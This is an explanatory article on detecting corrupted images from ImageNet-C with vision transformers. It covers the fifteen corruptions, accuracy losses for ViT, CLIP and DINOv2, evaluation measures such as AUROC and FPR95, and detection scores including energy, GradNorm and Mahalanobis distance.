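# Detecting corrupted images: out-of-distribution detection on ImageNet-C with vision transformers

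## What is ImageNet-C, and what does it mean to detect a corrupted image?

ImageNet-C is a set of photographs deliberately damaged in fifteen ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Each kind of damage is called a corruption and is applied at five levels of severity, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the dataset to measure how well image classifiers perform on poor-quality images. A clean image is an uncorrupted image from the ImageNet validation set.

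Researchers have since used the same images to test whether a program can tell that a picture is damaged, rather than whether a classifier still names the object correctly. This is a case of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding from a single input whether it differs from the data the model was trained on. The difficulty depends heavily on the type of corruption. Strong noise is easy to detect, but JPEG compression is not. The classifiers here are vision transformers, and most detection methods use the numbers that such a network computes while classifying an image.

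### How a vision transformer classifies an image

Standard ImageNet has 1,000 object classes and about 1.3 million training images. Researchers measure accuracy on a separate validation set of 50,000 images.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called the patch embedding. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original sizes, this vector also has 768 entries. The model adds a position embedding to each vector, because otherwise it would have no record of where the patch came from. It also adds a class token,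 an extra vector that corresponds to no part of the image, to the front of the sequence.

These 197 vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in ViT-Base. In each layer, self-attention first moves information between the vectors. It computes a weight for every pair of vectors based on how well they match under learned maps, then adds to each vector a weighted sum drawn from the whole sequence. A small network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, only the class token's vector is used as the model's representation of the image. The word "features" refers to the class token's vector at any layer.

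A final linear map turns the class token into 1,000 logits, one raw number per class. The softmax function converts these into probabilities. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j, where z_k is the logit for class k. The model predicts the class with the largest probability.

The exponential in that formula turns a small lead in the logits into a high probability. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives the leading class 88%, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned against treating the probability as the model's actual confidence. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave images of random noise an average top probability of 91%.

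### The fifteen corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program for each corruption and ran it over the ImageNet validation images. Fifteen corruptions at five severities make 75 versions of the set. The copy in TensorFlow's dataset library is listed as having 50,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels per version, or 3.75 million in total. The table follows the corruption code in YAMLE, a software library that adapted it from the original, and uses the settings for full-size images. Colour values run from 0 to 1. YAMLE's programmers rewrote motion blur, so that row may not exactly match the released images.

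| Group | Corruption | What the program does | Severity 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Adds a normally distributed random number to every colour value | standard deviation 0.08 → 0.38 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Redraws every value as a random count, as if few photons had arrived | count at full brightness 60 → 3 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Sets a random share of values to the minimum or maximum | share 3% → 27% |
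| Blur | Defocus blur | Averages each pixel over a disc | radius 3 → 10 pixels |
| Blur | Glass blur | Blurs slightly, swaps nearby pixels at random, blurs again | swap distance up to 1 → 4 pixels |
| Blur | Motion blur | Smears the image along a line at a random angle | spread 3 → 15 pixels |
| Blur | Zoom blur | Averages the image with enlarged copies of itself | largest enlargement about 10% → 30% |
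| Weather | Snow | Adds smeared random flakes to a paler version of the image | weight of the original 0.8 → 0.55 |
| Weather | Frost | Overlays a random piece of a frost picture | weight of the frost 0.4 → 0.75 |
| Weather | Fog | Adds a random fractal cloud and rescales | cloud strength 1.5 → 3 |
| Weather | Brightness | Adds a constant to the brightness channel | 0.1 → 0.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | Shrinks each value's distance from the image's mean colour | to 40% → 5% of the original |
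| Digital | Elastic transform | Stretches and displaces parts of the image | broad warps at 1–2, fine displacements at 3–5 |
| Digital | Pixelate | Shrinks the image and enlarges it again in blocks | to 60% → 25% of the side length |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Saves the image as a low-quality JPEG and reopens it | quality setting 25 → 7 |

Severity levels are comparable only within the same type of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, as their baseline, and it misclassified 43.5% of clean images. Averaged over the five severities, its error was 56.5% under brightness and 60.7% under JPEG compression, compared with 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 92.3% under impulse noise. "Severity 3" can therefore mean slight degradation or near-total loss of the object, depending on the corruption, and an average over corruptions combines both cases.

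The settings also depend on image size. In CIFAR-10-C, the 32-by-32-pixel variant, JPEG quality runs from 80 down to 40, which is much milder compression than the 25 to 7 used in the full-size set. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the same paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported that results on such small images do not predict robustness on larger ones. Detection results on CIFAR-10-C may not predict detection performance on larger images either.

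Hendrycks and Dietterich specify that networks should not be trained on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning methods. The rule also applies to detectors, because a detector trained on all fifteen corruptions has learned to recognise those particular effects, which is easier than noticing an unfamiliar one.

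Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every ImageNet-C image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so even an image in the Gaussian noise set has slight JPEG damage as well as noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that models did significantly worse on the released files than on the same corruptions applied in memory, apparently because of this extra compression. The official repository's instructions, mirrored in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, still strongly favour the released files because they make results repeatable. However, a detector that compares these files with the original photographs could in principle react to the extra compression as well as to the corruption.

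### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Corruptions change how an image looks but not its label. For example, a photo of a dog is still labeled "dog" after fog is added. This is called covariate shift, which *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines as P_test(X) ≠ P_train(X) while P_test(Y | X) = P_train(Y | X), where X is the image and Y is the label. Semantic shift is a change in what the images show, such as an animal of a class absent from training.

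The second condition holds somewhat less clearly at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object. If nobody can make out the dog in an image, "dog" is still the correct label only because the experimenter knows which photograph the program corrupted.

Many researchers reserve the term OOD for semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, on the ground that the classifier should be able to handle them. Under that definition, a detector that flags the foggy dog is wrong, even though it has correctly detected a corruption. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects to using a single yes-or-no label and argues that even within covariate shift, the right intervention depends on the kind of change. That seems right for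 ImageNet-C, where denoising might help with a grainy image but would not help with a pixelated one.

Whether a corruption is out-of-distribution depends on what the model has seen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on images scraped from the web, because those images already include plenty of blur and JPEG artefacts. They searched LAION-400M, a web-scraped dataset, and easily found images that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. They also created six new, more artificial distortions and measured how far each benchmark lies from LAION using FID, a distance between the features of two image sets. The FID was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new distortions.

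The FID figures rank the two benchmarks but do not show that ImageNet-C lies inside the LAION distribution. That claim depends on the search results and the high accuracy of web-trained models. Detection on ImageNet-C is well defined whether or not the claim is true, because the corrupted images are compared with clean ImageNet images. But a JPEG-compressed photograph may differ from those clean images and still be entirely familiar to a web-trained model.

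### Detecting damage, resisting it, and detecting errors

Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, concerns the worst small change that an attacker could tailor to the classifier. Detection is the task of deciding whether an input is corrupted, and a model can be good at detection but not robust, or robust but bad at detection. For example, if a classifier's final features were the same with or without fog, its accuracy would also be the same, but a detector that reads only those features couldn't tell whether an image had fog in it.

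Detection can also be divided into two tasks, shift detection and error detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated recognizing unfamiliar inputs and recognizing misclassified inputs as two related problems. On ImageNet-C, shift detection means separating all corrupted images from clean ones, whether or not the classifier still gets them right. Error detection means separating the images the classifier gets wrong from those it gets right. A foggy image of a dog that the model still labels "dog" should raise an alarm in shift detection but not in error detection. A clean photograph that the model misclassifies should raise an alarm only in error detection.

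### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector computes a detection score, one number per image, and flags the image when the score exceeds a threshold. Here, a higher score always means more anomalous, though some papers use the opposite sign. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes the two possible errors, flagging a clean image and missing a corrupted one. Raising the threshold makes the first error less frequent and the second more frequent. In theory, the best score is the likelihood ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which measures how much more probable the image is among corrupted images than among clean ones. No other score catches more corrupted images at the same rate of false alarms. Nobody knows p_ood or p_id for real photographs, so every practical score is a substitute for this ratio.

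Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of corrupted images flagged against the share of clean images flagged at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as one half.

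Suppose four clean images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four corrupted ones score 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5. There are 16 ways to pair a corrupted image with a clean one. The corrupted image at 2.5 scores higher than two clean images, the one at 3.5 scores higher than three, and the last two score higher than all four. The corrupted image therefore scores higher in 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 81%. Perfect separation gives 100%, and a random score gives 50%.

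The other common measure, FPR95, fixes one error rate and reports the other. Its meaning depends on which group a paper calls positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats the out-of-distribution images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of clean images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the out-of-distribution ones. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) treats the in-distribution images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the in-distribution ones. Lower is better in both cases, but the numbers can differ widely. In the example above, each group has only four images, so 95% has to mean all four, and both versions give 50%. If the corrupted score of 2.5 were 0.5 instead, catching every corrupted image would require flagging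 every clean one, so the first version would rise to 100% while the second stayed at 50%.

Neither measure depends on how common corrupted images are, which makes both convenient for comparing methods but misleading for predicting how well a detector will work in use. If a detector catches 95% of corrupted images and flags 5% of clean ones, and 1% of images are corrupted, then out of 10,000 images it will flag 95 correctly and 495 wrongly.

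An AUROC far below 50% means that a score separates clean from corrupted images but ranks them in the wrong order. At 20%, a corrupted image scores lower than a clean one in four pairs out of five, so reversing the score's sign raises the AUROC to 80%. However, the sign has to be chosen in advance, for all corruptions at once. A score that measures fine detail in the image, for instance, would tend to rise under noise and fall under blur, so either sign would rank one of the two backwards.

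An AUROC near 50% can also mislead. If two clean images score 2 and 3 and two corrupted ones score 1 and 4, half of the four clean-corrupted pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 50%. Yet a rule that flags scores below 2 or above 3 would separate the two groups perfectly.

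## How much accuracy do vision transformers lose under each corruption?

At the highest severity, a ViT-B/16 (a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) loses about 6 percentage points of accuracy under brightness and about 51 under contrast. It loses about 16 points under JPEG compression, less than under any other corruption except brightness. These losses matter for detection because a corruption can affect a score computed from the classifier's output only if it changes that output.

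### Corruption error and what it hides

Researchers usually summarise robustness on ImageNet-C with a single number, the mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich defined in two steps. Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is the model's total error over the five severities divided by AlexNet's:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

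The mCE is the average of the fifteen corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. For example, fog hides an object more than extra brightness does. They noted that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is the average error.

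Dividing by AlexNet's error hides how much accuracy a model loses, because AlexNet's average error is much lower for JPEG (60.7%) than for Gaussian noise (88.6%), according to OpenMMLab's *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error*, software that computes the mCE. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, has similar corruption errors on JPEG (77) and Gaussian noise (80). Multiplying these by AlexNet's error shows that ResNet-50 misclassifies about 47% of images under JPEG and 71% under Gaussian noise. It misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, so its accuracy falls by about 23 points under JPEG and 47 under Gaussian noise.

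Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error from every term in the numerator and denominator to measure how much a model declines rather than how good it is. The denominator is AlexNet's increase in error, which is only 17 points under JPEG, against 45 under Gaussian noise. As a result, ResNet-50's relative error is higher for JPEG than for Gaussian noise, at roughly 133% against 104%, even though ResNet-50 loses half as many points under JPEG. Plain accuracy is therefore a better guide for comparing corruptions with each other.

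### Accuracy on all fifteen corruptions

Most recent accuracy figures for each corruption come from papers on test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to the test images as they arrive. These papers also report the unadapted model's accuracy as a baseline. ViT-B/16 is still a common choice of model. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) and *Tempora* (2026) both test adaptation methods on it, and the ViT-B/16 column below comes from *Tempora*.

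The CLIP column comes from Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*. CLIP is a foundation model trained on images and their captions. It has an image encoder, here a ViT-L/14, and a text encoder, and each produces a vector called an embedding. CLIP can classify images without training on ImageNet's labels. It compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

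| Corruption | AlexNet accuracy (%), mean of severities 1–5 | ViT-B/16 accuracy (%), severity 5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 accuracy (%), severity 5 | Points CLIP loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 56.5 | about 84 | 73.0 | – |
| Contrast | 14.7 | 32.6 | 35.1 | 37.9 |
| Glass blur | 17.4 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 47.7 |
| Zoom blur | 20.2 | 44.8 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Elastic transform | 35.4 | 46.0 | 30.3 | 42.7 |
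| Defocus blur | 18.0 | 46.9 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Motion blur | 21.4 | 53.1 | 41.0 | 32.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 11.4 | 56.8 | 27.4 | 45.6 |
| Shot noise | 10.6 | 56.8 | 29.4 | 43.6 |
| Impulse noise | 7.7 | 57.5 | 28.7 | 44.3 |
| Snow | 13.3 | 62.2 | 49.8 | 23.2 |
| Frost | 17.3 | 62.6 | about 55, averaged with brightness | about 18, averaged with brightness |
| Fog | 18.1 | 65.7 | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| Pixelate | 28.2 | 67.0 | 53.5 | 19.5 |
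| JPEG compression | 39.3 | 67.6 | 42.2 | 30.8 |
| Brightness | 43.5 | 77.7 | about 55, averaged with frost | about 18, averaged with frost |
| Mean of the fifteen | 21.1 | 55.5 | 39.6 | 33.4 |

Three entries are inferred. The joint value for frost and brightness under CLIP is calculated from the other thirteen figures and the overall mean. The severity and clean accuracy for ViT-B/16 come from comparison with *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021). The ViT-B/16 in that paper reached 77.9% on clean images when trained only on standard ImageNet, and 84.0% when pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection. The model in *Tempora* scores 77.7% under brightness, so it must have been pretrained on a larger collection too. Its mean of 55.5% is ten points below the 65.8% that Bhojanapalli and colleagues found over all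 five severities, which fits severity 5, the usual setting in adaptation work.

The columns are better for comparing corruptions than for comparing models, because CLIP classifies images using only text descriptions of the classes, while ViT-B/16 learned the 1,000 classes from labelled examples. AlexNet's figures also include the milder severities.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks in 2021

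In 2021 it was unclear whether vision transformers, which cut images into separate patches, would be as robust as convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the whole image. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared the two using vision transformers with 86 to 632 million parameters and ResNets with 23 to 965 million. They used versions pretrained on standard ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (about 12.8 million), or JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million. All the models were then trained further on standard ImageNet. The ImageNet-C accuracies average all five severities and include the four extra corruptions, so each figure covers 95 versions of the validation set.

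The table compares ViT-L/16, with 307 million parameters, and ResNet-101x3, with 401 million.

| Pretraining data | ViT-L/16 clean (%) | ViT-L/16 corrupted (%) | ResNet-101x3 clean (%) | ResNet-101x3 corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.5 | 49.3 | 80.3 | 53.4 |
| ImageNet-21k | 85.1 | 70.0 | 84.5 | 63.1 |
| JFT-300M | 87.1 | 76.1 | 86.3 | 69.2 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, both models lose about 27 points of accuracy on corrupted images, and the ResNet is more accurate than the transformer on both clean and corrupted images. Training on the larger datasets gives the transformer an advantage in robustness. It is about seven points more accurate than the ResNet on corrupted images, although the two are within a point of each other on clean ones.

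Larger vision transformers were more accurate on corrupted images only when they were trained on enough data. With JFT-300M, accuracy rose from 67.7% for ViT-B/16 to 76.1% for ViT-L/16 and 78.7% for ViT-H/14, the largest model, but with ImageNet alone it fell from 52.2% for ViT-B/16 to 49.3% for ViT-L/16. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that transformers trained on little data are less robust than ResNets of comparable size. Their results support this for the large transformers, but ViT-B/16 slightly outperformed ResNet-50x3 (51.1%), which has more than twice as many parameters.

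Larger convolutional networks were also more robust. *The Many Faces* (2021) reports an mCE of 80.6 for ResNet-50, 74.0 for ResNet-152 and 68.5 for a 500-layer ResNet.

### Do transformers resist noise and blur for a reason of their own?

The transformer design alone does not make a model resistant to noise. The three kinds of noise were AlexNet's worst corruptions, but they fall in the middle of the range for ViT-B/16, which still classifies about 57% of noisy images correctly at severity 5. CLIP's image encoder is a larger vision transformer, yet noise lowers its accuracy by 44 to 46 points. The two models also differ in their training data, their training objective and how they classify, and the fifteen-corruption table does not show how much each difference contributes.

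One proposed explanation for the effect of blur is that it removes fine detail, which should hurt a network that recognises objects by surface texture more than one that relies on shape. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured reliance on shape with 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, counting how often a model classified an image by its shape. Transformers with 32-pixel patches did so more often than those with 16-pixel patches. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, for example, the rates were 58.3% for ViT-L/32 and 48.3% for ViT-L/16. But ViT-L/32 was less accurate on ImageNet-C, at 65.1% against 70.0%. Greater reliance on shape did not bring greater overall robustness, although an average over all corruptions could hide a benefit for blur.

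They also tested whether transformers need to combine information from distant parts of an image. Blocking attention between distant patches reduced accuracy only gradually. The experiment used only clean images, so it doesn't show whether attention to distant patches helps transformers resist noise, which it could do by averaging out random errors over many patches.

More recent evidence on blur is also limited. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites an evaluation of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, who found that the encoder's architecture strongly affects its sensitivity to blur. Erol also applied mild blur to 100 images that two vision-language models had both handled correctly. Each model then got three wrong, which is too few to reveal a difference between them.

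### What newer models have changed

The main change since 2021 is in the backbones, the pretrained networks whose features other programs use. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) scores a range of them on ImageNet-C at each severity, with higher scores being worse. The scores cannot be plain error rates, because ViT-B/16 scores 7.1 at severity 1 but misclassifies about twice that percentage of clean images, so they are most useful for ranking the models.

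| Backbone | Training data | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k and ImageNet | 7.1 | 20.8 | 50.1 | 25.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 6.7 | 19.3 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| DINOv1 ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 11.7 | 32.7 | 63.8 | 35.5 |
| DINOv2-B | LVD-142M | 6.0 | 16.2 | 38.4 | 19.3 |
| DINOv2-L | LVD-142M | 3.6 | 9.2 | 23.4 | 11.4 |
| DINOv2-G | LVD-142M | 3.3 | 7.9 | 19.0 | 9.6 |

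DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels or captions. Its largest model loses less accuracy at severity 5 than ViT-B/16 does at severity 3. The amount of training data alone does not explain this. DINOv2-L was trained on 142 million images, yet its mean score (lower is better) is about half that of a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on about two billion. The training method or the way the images are selected seems to matter as well.

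The largest DINOv2 model (2023) has an mCE of 28.2 on the leaderboard *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50. If its corruption errors are similar across the fifteen types, its average error is roughly 22%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the next model in the series is more robust to ImageNet-C than all the other backbones in its comparison. That model was slightly behind a competitor on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain difficult but uncorrupted photographs.

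DINOv2's robustness shows partly in how little its features change when an image is corrupted. *Align & Invert* (2025) compared its patch features for 100 ImageNet images before and after blurring or lowering the resolution. They stayed close to the clean images' features even when the corrupted images looked badly degraded. As with fog, this stability makes the corruption harder to detect.

### How corruption changes CLIP's embeddings

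Bao and colleagues found a regular pattern in how corruption changes CLIP's embeddings. They measured two kinds of spread. Between-class variance is the average squared distance from each class's mean embedding to the mean embedding of all images. Within-class variance is the average squared distance from each image's embedding to its class mean. Good classification needs the class means to be far apart and the embeddings within each class to be close together.

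Within-class and between-class variance both shrank as severity rose, under all fifteen corruptions. Images of dogs, for example, became more similar to one another but also to images of cars. Bao and colleagues call this variance collapse. They compared both variances with accuracy in 76 settings (fifteen corruptions at five severities, plus clean images). For ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-C, the correlation with accuracy was 0.93 for between-class variance and 0.78 for within-class variance. For ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small images with 100 classes, the figures were 0.98 and 0.86.

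High correlations are expected here, because almost anything that worsens with severity will correlate with accuracy. The gap between the two correlations is more informative because it suggests that the distance between classes matters more than general shrinkage. Both variances describe a set of labelled images, so neither can be used directly as a detection score for a single image.

Bao and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model that has two classes. They divide each image's internal representation into four parts:

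- a class signal, equal to μ for one class and −μ for the other;
- d_irr entries of irrelevant content, such as the background, each randomly +1 or −1;
- a shift s·δ, where s is the severity and δ is the same for every image;
- d_noise entries of random noise, each +s or −s.

CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1. In the simplified model this means dividing by a length whose square is D = ‖μ‖² + d_irr + s²‖δ‖² + s²·d_noise. With many images, the variances approach:

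between-class variance = ‖μ‖² / D

within-class variance = (d_irr + s²·d_noise) / D

Suppose ‖μ‖² = 20, d_irr = 60, ‖δ‖² = 15 and d_noise = 5. For clean images s = 0, so D = 80, the between-class variance is 0.25 and the within-class variance is 0.75. At s = 2, D doubles to 160, the between-class variance halves to 0.125, and the within-class variance falls to 80/160 = 0.5. Both variances fall because the total length is fixed and the corruption takes up part of it.

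Bao and colleagues observed that within-class variance falls as severity rises, which suggests that corruptions push many images in a common direction. If a corruption added only random noise (δ = 0), the variance would rise with severity. It falls only when the common shift is large enough relative to the noise.

However, shrinkage alone cannot cause errors in this simplified model. Every image at a given severity has the same D, so the division reduces its similarity to both class descriptions by the same factor, and the closer one stays closer. A prediction changes only if the shift or the noise moves the embedding nearer to the wrong description. Variance collapse may therefore be a sign of the damage rather than its cause.

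Bao and colleagues' method, also called Mint, provides a more direct test. It adjusts the encoder's normalisation layers to push apart the groups of images that CLIP assigns to different classes, and moves each class's text embedding towards the images in its group. Accuracy at severity 5 rose from 39.6% to 47.0%, while accuracy on clean images rose only from 73.0% to 75.6%. The gains were largest for contrast (13.8 points), elastic transform (13.6), JPEG (12.4) and glass blur (11.9), and much smaller for Gaussian noise (5.6), defocus blur (5.0) and shot noise (4.9). This partly fits the simplified model, in which an adjustment can suppress a common shift more easily than random noise. Defocus blur fits less well, perhaps because it removes detail that no adjustment can restore. Because the method changes two things at once, these results don't prove that separating the classes caused the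 improvement.

Another experiment suggests that the common shift causes only a small part of the accuracy loss. For SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, *SwordBench* looked for a single direction in the final features that marks a given corruption, then removed it. Most methods found directions that identified shot noise and glass blur almost perfectly, but even the best removal recovered only 7% of the accuracy lost to shot noise and 19% of that lost to glass blur.

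### Where JPEG stands in the ranking

For ViT-B/16, the most damaging corruptions at severity 5 are contrast and glass blur, followed by zoom blur, elastic transform, defocus blur and motion blur. The three kinds of noise come next, then snow, frost, fog, pixelate, JPEG and brightness. The ranking depends on the corruption strengths that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose, and it differs between models. For CLIP ViT-L/14, glass blur and the three kinds of noise are the most damaging, and contrast is seventh.

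JPEG is the second mildest corruption for both AlexNet and ViT-B/16. It is the third mildest for the CLIP model in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which scores 33.5% under JPEG and 25.7% on average. For CLIP ViT-L/14, JPEG is only the fifth or sixth mildest, depending on the exact figure for frost. That model loses 30.8 points under JPEG, close to its average loss of 33.4. Brightness is the only corruption that is milder than JPEG for all of these models.

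Adapting the model can recover some of the accuracy lost under the harsher corruptions. In *Tempora*, an adaptation method called NEO raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 under contrast from 32.6% to 58.6%, so many of the low-contrast images still contained enough information to identify the object. Under JPEG compression, NEO added only 1.2 points.

At severity 5, ViT-B/16 still classifies about two thirds of the JPEG-compressed images correctly, compared with one third of the low-contrast ones. A detector of classification errors should therefore flag about a third of the JPEG-compressed images and two thirds of the low-contrast ones, while a detector of distribution shift should flag them all.

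## How do detection scores work on a vision transformer?

All the detection scores below work on a trained classifier without retraining it. They differ in whether they use its logits, the gradient of a loss, or its features.

In the formulas, h is the class token's vector after the last layer, with d entries (768 in ViT-Base). The logits are z = Wᵀh + b, where the matrix W holds the learned weights of the final linear map and b holds a constant for each class. C is the number of classes, p_k is the softmax probability of class k, and log is the natural logarithm. A formula here has the opposite sign from the one in its original paper if that paper gives clean images higher scores.

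### Scores from the output

The simplest scores use only the logits:

- maximum softmax probability: 1 − max_k p_k
- maximum logit: −max_k z_k
- energy: −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability as their baseline in 2016. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) takes the energy score from energy-based models. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the general form, −T log Σ_k exp(z_k/T), where T is a temperature and T = 1 gives the formula above. The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax, so the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax divides out.

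A network with three classes might give the logits (8, 2, 1) for a clean image, (7, 2, 1) for a mildly damaged one and (4, 2, 1) for a badly damaged one. The table adds two cases, one in which every logit of the clean image falls by 1 and one in which a second class has the same logit as the first.

| Image | Logits | Softmax confidence, max p_k | Softmax score | Maximum logit score | Energy score |
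|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (8, 2, 1) | 0.997 | 0.003 | −8 | −8.00 |
| Mildly damaged | (7, 2, 1) | 0.991 | 0.009 | −7 | −7.01 |
| Badly damaged | (4, 2, 1) | 0.844 | 0.156 | −4 | −4.17 |
| All logits lower | (7, 1, 0) | 0.997 | 0.003 | −7 | −7.00 |
| Two classes level | (8, 8, 1) | 0.500 | 0.500 | −8 | −8.69 |

Mild damage lowers the leading logit by one point but the confidence by only 0.006, because the leading class already had nearly all the probability. The small drop in confidence doesn't by itself affect the softmax score's AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. In the first three rows, only the leading logit changes, and all three scores put the images in the same order.

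The scores change differently in the last two rows. When every logit falls by the same amount, the softmax score does not change, while the maximum logit and energy scores both rise. When a second class's logit rises to match the highest, the softmax score rises sharply, the maximum logit score stays the same, and the energy score falls, so the ambiguous image looks more normal than the clean one. Energy equals −max_k z_k + log(max_k p_k), so for a given highest logit, a less certain prediction lowers the energy score. The second term is close to zero for confident predictions, so energy and maximum logit usually rank images in much the same order.

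None of these scores can detect a corruption that doesn't change the logits, however obvious the damage is to a person. They can also raise false alarms on clean photographs that are hard to classify. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and finds that softmax confidence depends strongly on whether the classifier is right. Softmax confidence separates unfamiliar images from correctly classified clean images much better than from misclassified ones. This helps it detect classification errors but is a drawback when detecting shift.

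### GradNorm

A gradient measures how much a loss would change if each weight of the network changed slightly. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed GradNorm, which uses the size of this gradient as a score. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/C, with the softmax output:

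KL = Σ_k (1/C) · log[(1/C) / p_k]

The calculation needs no label. Huang and colleagues expected larger gradients for familiar images, because a confident prediction is far from uniform.

They obtained their best results by taking only the weights of the final linear map and adding up the absolute values of their gradients. In that case the score has a simple closed form. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/C. The weight that connects feature i to class k multiplies h_i, so its gradient is h_i(p_k − 1/C). Adding up the absolute values over all features and classes gives a product, and a minus sign makes higher scores more anomalous:

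GradNorm score = −(Σ_i |h_i|) · (Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|)

The second factor depends only on the softmax output. For the clean, mildly damaged and badly damaged images in the example, it is 1.33, 1.32 and 1.02. Like the softmax score, it would not change if all the logits fell by the same amount. The first factor adds information about the overall size of the features. GradNorm can therefore detect a corruption that shrinks the features while the prediction stays confident. It can also miss one that makes the features larger and the prediction less certain, because the two effects cancel. A vision transformer normalises the class token just before the final linear map, which limits how much the first factor can vary. This factor may therefore help GradNorm less on a transformer than on the convolutional networks that Huang and colleagues tested.

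They also found that gradients from the last layer worked better than gradients from earlier blocks. But their test images showed unfamiliar objects, scenes and textures, so this ranking may not hold for noise or blur on familiar objects.

### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class mean, relative to how much features normally vary. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied it to vision transformers. A program first runs the training images through the network and averages the features of each class k to get its mean μ_k. It then computes a single covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, from the deviations of the N training images from their own class means:

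S = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i − μ_{y_i})(h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ

Here h_i is the feature vector of training image i and y_i is its class. For a new image with features h,

Mahalanobis score = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

The inverse matrix S⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which features normally vary little. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A shift of 1 adds 1/4 = 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 1/0.01 = 100 in the second. A corruption that moves the features in a direction in which clean images barely differ can therefore produce a very large score even if it doesn't change the prediction or its confidence.

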